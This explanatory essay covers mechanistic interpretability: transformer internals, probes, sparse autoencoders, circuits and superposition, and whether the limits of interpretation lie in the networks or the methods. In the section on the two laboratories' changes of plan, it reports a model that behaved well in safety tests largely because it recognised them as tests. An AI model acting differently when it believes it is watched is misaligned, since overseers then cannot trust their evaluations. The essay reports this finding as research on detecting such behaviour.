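# Are limits in interpreting neural networks features of the models or of our tools?

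## What do researchers look for inside a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts step by step until the network's outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the network's layout and training process but not the individual weights, and in a large network they cannot tell from the weights how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Those in the field's mechanistic branch study the network's internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes this work as reverse engineering in three steps: split the network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers have run into trouble at every step, and they disagree about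 whether the networks or the methods are the cause.

### How a transformer computes its answer

Most of this research now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" the highest score.

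The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own. A layer consists of an attention step followed by an MLP block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling, the effect of one layer is:

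new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself. Because it is a sum, a researcher can split it into its terms and ask how much each component contributed to the score of "Paris". The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

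Attention moves information between positions. At the last word of the prompt, "is", the stream at first contains nothing about France. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" moves information about the country to the position where the model produces its answer.

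The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector h by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream:

MLP output = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

A neuron is one entry of the longer list in the middle, σ(W₁h + b₁). Its output is a single number, which the block multiplies by a fixed vector and adds to the stream. A common choice for σ replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Researchers think much factual recall happens in these blocks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealised example in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a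 single large weight from it to "in San Francisco" is enough to store the fact.

### Activations, directions and features

A neuron's activation is the value it takes on a given input. The vector of all the values at one layer is also called an activation, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is a fixed vector. To measure how strongly an activation points in that direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis.

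The axes inside an MLP block are special because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately, but the residual stream has no special axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore have no reason to expect individual entries of the stream to be meaningful, and they look for meaningful directions instead.

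A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about France". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the representation must also affect the behaviour that goes with the concept. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent input features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's popularity in machine learning to a 2022 formulation. The standard example comes from some language models of the early 2010s, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed vector stood for gender.

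The hypothesis has a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, and a weak form, in which some are. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong form. They regard the weak form as hard to refute, because if it fails for one feature, layer or model, it could still be true for others.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. A researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with the property (say, whether the prompt names a European country), and trains the classifier to predict the label. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the layer. Success does not establish that the network uses the information, since later layers may ignore it. Failure is also hard to interpret, as Lee and colleagues show with a network trained on records of the board game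 Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99 per cent when trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece".

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels and no guess about what the network represents. An SAE takes in a very large sample of activations from one place in the network and learns a dictionary of directions, its latents, such that a few of them add up to approximately any given activation:

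activation ≈ constant + Σ (strength of latent i) × (direction of latent i)

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion activations and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents. A person or another language model labels a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers can make the modest claim that latents are easier to understand than neurons, or the more ambitious claim that latents are the features the network itself uses.

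Circuit analysis starts with a model, a set of prompts that call for one behaviour, and a measure of success such as the score of the correct answer. Researchers then switch off or replace parts of the network, which is called ablation, and measure how far the score falls. The parts that matter, with the connections between them, form the circuit, and researchers claim that this circuit produces the behaviour. To support the claim, they check that the behaviour suffers without the circuit and that the circuit reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Few circuits pass both checks and stay small, and Barez and colleagues report that circuits usually explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. The results also depend heavily on whether researchers set the missing part to zero, to its average, or to its value on a different prompt. *Are Causal Neuron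 Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing neurons and resampling their values led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### What a full explanation would contain

If researchers completely understood how a twelve-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", they might explain it as follows. At the word "France", the residual stream contains a direction that represents the country. A head in layer 8 copies this direction to the final position. In layer 10, eleven neurons respond when the France direction appears with a direction that represents "a capital city comes next", and they add a vector that raises the score of "Paris". A weaker route through a head in layer 9 supplies a fifth of the total increase.

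Researchers could use such an account to predict the results of experiments they had not yet run. If they replaced the France direction at the final position with a Poland direction, the model should answer "Warsaw". If they silenced the eleven neurons, "Paris" should lose most of its lead, but the model should still name the French currency. The account would also include its limits, such as whether the same parts handle Japan or the wording "France's capital city is". An explanation of this kind is faithful if it matches the computation the network performs, so a plausible explanation that fails these tests is not faithful.

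The real case partly resembles the invented one. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers, names capitals. They combined 15 sentence templates with 15 countries and replaced the outputs of individual heads with averages over prompts about other countries. Two heads carried the country's name to the final position, and a late MLP block pushed the stream from the country towards its capital. But one of those heads could also turn countries into capitals without the MLP block, and the last layer lowered the score of the correct answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found four separate mechanisms in prompts that call for a fact. Each contributes to wrong answers as well as right ones, and the four together work better than any one alone. A complete explanation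 of how a model answers even a five-word prompt therefore has to include the parallel mechanisms and how much each contributes.

### Where explanations break down

Unlike the eleven neurons in the invented model, many real neurons don't have a clear job. In the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no short label fits it. Researchers commonly suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

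SAEs were meant to solve this problem, but the latents they learn depend partly on the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in those numbers. In one pair, trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents each, only 30 per cent of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. In another pair, both SAEs had a latent for adverbs of frequency such as "often". But one also had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest match in the other responded to odd characters inside longer, often non-English words.

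More than one circuit can explain the same behavior in a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could enumerate every candidate circuit. Many different circuits computed the function without error, and a single circuit often allowed several valid interpretations. The paper describes such explanations as not identifiable, a term from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out, so that two sound analyses must agree.

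Some explanations are unfaithful, and their clarity makes this hard to notice. A saliency map shades the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier most. Barez and colleagues cite work in which such maps highlighted parts of the input that the model was insensitive to. Explanations in words can be unfaithful too. If asked how it arrived at "Paris", the imaginary model could write that it had gone through a list of European capitals, although no part of its computation resembles a list.

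One of two ways to read these failures is that networks lack the clean parts researchers look for. Training rewards good predictions, not tidy internals, so a neuron may respond to four topics because the network uses the mixture itself. Two dictionaries may differ because no correct dictionary exists, a short explanation may be false because no short explanation is true, and rival circuits may all be real.

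On the second reading, the parts exist but the methods miss them. The neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts because the network's real units are directions across many neurons. Training an SAE can end in any of many imperfect solutions. Paulo and Belrose explain their result mathematically in this way, but they conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features "truly used". Rival circuits may pass because the tests are too weak to rule out the wrong ones, and a saliency map may measure the wrong quantity.

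Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models consist of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they took no side. A single failure can also come partly from the model and partly from the tool. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained from many random starts and found that the latents that reappear carry most of the signal relevant to the network's predictions. The unstable latents had little effect individually, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred from run to run. For example, if a network represents something with a plane, a two-dimensional slice of activation space, an SAE has to describe that plane with particular directions, and each run can settle on different ones. The directions would then depend on the tool even though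 the plane is part of the network.

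## What would make a limit belong to the model and not to the tool?

To tell how much of a failure comes from the network and how much from the tool, as in the example of the plane, researchers have to say what they expect to find inside a network. "Clean structure" can refer to at least four properties, and a network can have some without the others.

### Four meanings of clean structure

One meaning is that only a few parts of the model matter on any given input. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the open-weight language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

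"Clean" can also mean that each part has a single role. Whether polysemantic neurons fail this standard, as they seem to, depends on how one defines a role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the model's output in contexts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron has two unrelated roles if they are defined by its inputs, but one if they are defined by its output.

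Some researchers who say that a network has structure mean that the whole network has a short description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines structure as compressibility: a system has structure if describing the process behind its behaviour takes fewer bits than recording the behaviour. An ideal pendulum has a lot of structure, because an equation and a starting position replace an endless table of measurements. How short a description can be depends on how much error it may contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that a maximally precise explanation of a network would capture a lot of noise along with the signal. How sparse a description can be also depends on how much error is acceptable. A 2.9 per cent rise in loss may be negligible to someone who wants to steer a model but too much for someone who has to guarantee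 its behaviour.

The remaining meaning is that the network has a unique decomposition, which would make its parts identifiable.

Simple systems show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. In a table of random telephone numbers, each lookup uses one entry and each entry serves one purpose, but no description of the table is shorter than the table itself. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, has a formula that fits on one line, but every input number affects every output number. XOR has more than one short description. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

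Language models seem to be similarly mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so the mechanism was not small even though its parts had clear roles.

Even perfectly readable features could have tangled connections, according to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Suppose feature i adds the vector wᵢ to the residual stream and feature j responds to the direction rⱼ. The direct connection between them then has the strength

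vᵢⱼ = rⱼ · wᵢ

Under superposition these vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so many connections are nonzero even though they serve no purpose in the network. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together in real text can have a strong connection of this kind, and a researcher reading only the weights would mistake it for part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens.

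### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

If a method gives a confusing result and a better method gives a clear one on the same network, the limit was in the first method. The J-lens, a 2026 method that reads out the concepts present at a network's middle layers as words, is a small example. It relies on Jacobians, tables of how strongly later values in the network respond to small changes in earlier ones, and averages them over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. In a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens, a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and learns to discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It found the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. The network was the same, so the J-lens had missed at least some of those steps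 because of its own limits.

A clearer readout can still be inaccurate, however. The J++ lens also filters out words that its designers consider spurious, which could make the readout tidier than the activations behind it. Researchers therefore need to check that the improved result also predicts what the network does. A failure that persists through every improvement supports the view that the network lacks the structure, but a tool nobody has tried yet may still find it.

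Researchers can also test a tool on a system they built themselves, so they already know how it works. If the tool gives the wrong answer there, it has a fault that doesn't depend on the nature of trained networks. That fault may not explain the tool's failures on a language model, because systems built for such tests are usually small and follow a plan.

A related check is to run the tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the tool finds features as good as those it finds in a trained network, such features are not evidence of learned structure, and the tool's earlier successes become doubtful, though some could still be real. A random network preserves some of the structure in its input, so a feature for French text may reflect the text rather than training.

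Agreement between independent tools suggests that a finding reflects structure in the network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding but did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had reason to distrust the descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model represented its situation as a test, though it had not written this. The researchers checked their audit findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts.

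Several methods can make the same mistake because they share an assumption, even though they are unlikely to make it by chance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE accepts that features are directions and that few are active at once. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ten SAEs of one design could give the same results on a network that violates all these assumptions. Different results are also ambiguous, since two tools can describe the same plane with different axes.

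A proof that a task is impossible may not show that the limit belongs to the model, because the proof may not cover every method or the networks that training produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a proof by Locatello and colleagues that, in general, the separate factors behind a set of data, such as the shape and colour of pictured objects, cannot be recovered without labels. This is because a different, mixed set of factors can produce exactly the same data. But the proof applies only to methods that assume nothing about the factors. If a researcher assumes that few factors are active at once, the problem may be solvable, and the question becomes whether that assumption is true. Proofs that a task would take too long to compute are limited in a similar way, because they usually concern the worst possible network, which training may never produce.

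### Wrong levels and missing concepts

Interpretation can also fail because researchers describe a network at the wrong level. Tigges and colleagues list three results that would have shown neurons to be an intractable unit of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire. All three could be true of a network that is orderly at the level of directions or groups of neurons.

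Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. For a pocket calculator, the computational level is the goal of adding numbers, the algorithmic level is the steps, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying the one, and the implementation level is the transistors. Someone who studied a single transistor would find nothing that resembles carrying. Researchers already know the implementation level of a neural network almost completely, because it consists of matrix multiplications with known weights. They want to understand the other two levels, but working them out from the implementation may be hard or even impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this problem to the unsettled question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics.

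Sometimes the right level of explanation lies outside the network. A chatbot that searches the web and runs programs is a larger system that contains a model, and a feature in the model may only point to a process that happens elsewhere. An explanation of the model alone will then be incomplete, even if the tool is accurate and the network is orderly.

The difficulty may also lie with the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a model uses from those humans understand. People can learn some of the model's unfamiliar concepts with effort, but others, which they call alien concepts, might have no effective translation into human terms. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, a perfect tool would produce a correct account that nobody could follow.

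Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts can learn a machine's concepts. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They kept concepts that were absent from human games and that a second network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve a set of chess positions, studied the moves AlphaZero chose in positions that illustrated the concepts, and tried to solve a new set. All four did better on the second set.

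The result is evidence against the idea that humans cannot grasp concepts that are new to them. But four players are too few to estimate the size of the effect. A more important limitation is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that the second network could learn, so the study leaves open how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. Chess players can also get better at choosing moves without being able to say what they have learned.

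### Is there an explanation to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. Their argument starts from generalisation, the ability to handle inputs that were not in the training data. The world has regularities, which the training data reflect. A network can generalise only to the extent that it has learned or approximated these regularities, and structure forms inside it as it does so. On this view, researchers should aim for an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of that structure. They count an explanation as faithful to the degree that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

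The argument gives good reason to expect some structure, but it mainly supports compressibility, and only relative to the data. A model may be far smaller than the text it learned from and still be far too large for anyone to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also observe that compression does not guarantee clarity, since a zip file need not be easier to understand than the original. They accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

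To get from structure to human understanding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi need a further premise, which they call explanatory optimism. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form holds that humans can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and leave it to others to define "most". They consider the weak form a precondition for the field and say that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider their work.

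In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts replies to people who think meaningful interpretability is impossible. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that humans built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. Present methods may well be inadequate, but he takes that as a reason to look for others.

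The comparison with biology is also less encouraging in one way, because a biologist who fails to explain a cell can blame poor instruments. Interpretability researchers, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, can measure every activation exactly, repeat any experiment and change any value they like. A lack of access therefore can't explain why they still don't understand these networks. The difficulty must come from the analysis, from the size of the true explanation, or from both.

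In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that complex systems generally resist explanation in terms of their smallest parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and a very large model may likewise have no mechanistic account short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down by studying patterns of activity across the whole network.

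Even if every neuron had one role, the complete explanation could still run to millions of pages, so evidence about neurons does little to refute the sceptics. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), reports vision networks that stay legible across a 300-fold range of sizes, but this is evidence about the parts more than about the length of the full explanation. Potts and the sceptics disagree about how fast that length grows as models get larger. Researchers could test this by measuring how long an explanation must be to reach a fixed level of accuracy at each model size. If its length grew much more slowly than the models did, the analogy with weather would be much weaker.

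### Two laboratories change their plans

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the leading teams in the field, gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues explain that they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by measurable success on them. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

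Some of the team's reasons concern models. Superposition can extend across layers, and modern systems work through long conversations and use outside software. Networks also show self-repair, which means that when a researcher disables one part, other parts compensate. Self-repair is a property of the network, but it causes trouble mainly for ablation and similar methods. Other reasons concern tools, such as SAEs, which leave a significant part of the activations unexplained. The team sees no sign that this error is going away.

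The team's experience with SAEs also shows how hard it is to learn about networks from such failures. For the first half of 2024, its researchers measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations and how few latents this took, but they say in hindsight that this taught them little "either way" about whether SAEs could lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. They learned more from practical tasks. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of but perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

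An Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 particularly impressed the team. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. The researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. The intervention required very little understanding of the model. Only months earlier, Potts had written that he knew of no success story for interpretability in AI safety.

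But a crude method can be useful even when the network has a complete and elegant explanation, and an accurate explanation can be useless for the task at hand. The DeepMind team does not claim to have shown that full reverse engineering is impossible, and it says that more time and investment might make ambitious goals achievable.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research into model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey first argues that the work is urgent because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less reliable for catching problems, and because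 Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly. Neither reason implies that networks lack interpretable components, and ten days earlier the company had published Shone and Dunlap's argument that neurons are more readable than people thought.

The two decisions are therefore strong evidence about priorities but weak evidence about models. DeepMind's is also moderate evidence about the tools of 2024 and 2025. One commenter on DeepMind's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a long-standing critic of the mechanistic approach, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another objected that demanding results within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. If that objection is right, the change of plan will leave fewer people looking for complete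 explanations, and a continued failure to find them will be weaker evidence that none exist.

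## Do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

Superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, is a claim about models rather than our tools. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, even a better tool will not find a separate neuron for each feature.

Geometry makes it plausible that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. A space with d dimensions can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two directions picked at random almost always have a dot product between −0.1 and 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Packing features this way causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

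### The toy model of 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough for them to watch this happen. The input x is a list of numbers, each of which stands for the strength of one feature. A feature is zero on some share of the inputs, which the researchers can vary, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild x from it:

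h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how strongly h points in each of these directions, the bias b shifts each measurement up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

summed over all features and inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so mistakes about important features cost more.

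In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active all the time, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, first by putting pairs in exactly opposite directions and then, as the features became rarer still, by using more complicated arrangements. A version without ReLU never represented more than five features, however rare they were.

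Representing another feature lowers the loss because the network can reproduce that feature, but it also raises the loss by interfering with the others. Without ReLU, the benefit never outweighs the interference. ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so when only one feature is active, interference that pushes the other outputs below zero doesn't add to the loss, because their correct value is zero. A negative bias also helps by pushing small positive interference below zero.

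### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, are represented in two dimensions by directions that form a regular pentagon. If each direction is an arrow of length 1, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, while non-neighbouring arrows have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. If each active feature has the value 1, setting every bias to −0.309 exactly cancels the interference between neighbours.

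| Active features | Reading of the active features | Reading of the other features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.691 | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1.0 each | 0 |
| Two non-neighbours | 0 each | 0.309 for the feature between them, 0 for the rest |

When one feature is active, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, which is too low but still identifies the right feature. Trained networks compensate by making the arrows slightly longer. When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.309 to the other's reading and the bias subtracts 0.309, so both readings are exactly 1.0.

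When two non-neighbouring features are active together, the network loses both, because each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into zero. The feature between them receives 0.309 from each, minus the bias of 0.309, so the network outputs 0.309 for it although it is absent from the input.

The arrangement helps only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 2 per cent of inputs. If each is active half the time, that happens on 81 per cent of inputs, and the network does better by representing two features properly and dropping the other three.

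Real features are not independent. A text about France, for example, is more likely than most to mention capital cities. Features also differ in importance. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be less regular for these reasons, and they suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model. The experiment establishes that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not whether it does so in language models.

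### Mixed neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible cause. A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

The network may simply use directions that don't line up with its neurons. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, x and y. One natural method uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

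and approximates the two squares with separate groups of neurons. A neuron in the first group fires when x is large and also when y is large, so it looks polysemantic to anyone who varies one input at a time. Yet there are only two quantities to represent and nothing is short of space. A change of axes would separate x from y perfectly, and under superposition no change of axes can do that for all the features.

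Random initialisation can have the same effect. Some neurons will happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features before training begins. If those features rarely occur together, the mixture causes few errors, so there is little pressure during training to separate them, and both responses may grow stronger. *Superposition without compression* argues similarly that only a tiny fraction of the weight settings that give a low loss have one feature per neuron, so training will usually end at a mixed solution even when the network has enough capacity to avoid one. The argument is weaker for MLP neurons than for the residual stream, because the special axes of an MLP block make training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons.

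Different networks also share some overlaps between concepts, which would be unlikely if the overlaps were purely accidental. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found counterintuitive interference patterns that two small models shared. Interventions based on those patterns changed the behaviour of larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in predictable ways. At least some of the overlaps therefore come from something the models have in common, such as regularities in their training data.

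A representation may also not be linear, in which case one direction can mean different things at different strengths. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations at four different strengths, steered the model towards four different tasks. Because Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, the result is better evidence of how a network can respond to a direction than of how it normally uses one. But it is hard to reconcile with the superposition hypothesis's assumption that each direction represents one feature.

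Finally, the neuron may track a single concept that the researcher does not know. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics would see a neuron that tracks entropy as responding sometimes to heat and sometimes to the mixing of gases.

Cammarata, who helped find the image-model circuit that first served as an example of superposition, now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation and composition instead.

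### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to reproduce its input. *Alternative Models of Superposition* points out that the toy model's ReLU mainly removes interference and does not learn any nonlinear rule. An MLP block in a language model has a harder task because it must combine features into new ones. To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model needs a feature that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but to neither alone. Researchers call it computation in superposition when a layer computes more of these combinations than it has neurons by having them share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained small models that computed absolute values in this way.

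A network with six neurons and hand-picked weights shows the mechanism. Given a first name and a last name, it must recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Each neuron covers four of the athletes, and each athlete has a different set of three neurons. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 1 if the last name does, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU, so it fires only if both names belong to its athletes. The output sums the neurons' activations and subtracts 2.5.

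"Peyton Manning" activates all three of Manning's neurons and scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which counts as famous. "Peyton Ruth" is not a famous person, but the name activates the two neurons that Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share. It scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the network correctly rejects it. Each neuron fires for some names that aren't famous, but the combined score is still correct. The saving in neurons grows with the number of names, and twelve neurons are enough for 64 people.

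A second solution needs only two neurons and has no superposition of this kind. It gives every famous first name its own number and the matching last name the negative of that number, so famous pairs add up to zero. For example, Babe is +1 and Ruth is −1, while Peyton is +2 and Manning is −2. One neuron fires if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, and if either fires, the pair is not famous. These two neurons can handle any number of people, as long as no two people share a first or last name. When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, it used a mixture of the two methods.

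We therefore can't infer superposition from the fact that a model knows more facts than it has neurons. However, the two-neuron solution detects only that a name is famous and doesn't identify the person, so a later layer couldn't use its output to retrieve the person's sport. For that, a network needs something more like the voting method, or another way to store facts across its weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that sets the weights of an MLP without any training. The resulting MLP stores facts as compactly as information theory allows and works inside a transformer block. The number of facts it can hold depends on the number of weights, which is far larger than the number of neurons. This shows that such storage is possible, but trained models may store their facts differently.

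Computing in superposition gets harder when a network has to do it several times in a row. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) studies how to pack many small networks into one larger network with several layers. Correcting a mistake in an earlier version of the framework showed that errors in the computation grew uncontrollably from layer to layer. In the repaired construction, most of the remaining error comes from active circuits whose signals leak into circuits that should be inactive. The construction works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the large network's neurons.

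Apparent examples of computation in superposition in trained networks can also mislead. One toy model seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that it was mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream, and they doubt that it computes in superposition.

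### Evidence from real language models

Gurnee and colleagues provided early evidence from language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They trained probes that could use only a few neurons to look for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a probe did well with one neuron, that neuron might be a dedicated detector for the feature. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as whether the text is in French. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, but a small group of them together could pick out a specific phrase such as "social security".

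The early-layer result looks a lot like the voting network, and for some years it was among the better reasons to believe in superposition among neurons. It does not prove superposition, because the probes did not show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Neurons that mix features for one of the other reasons could give the same result.

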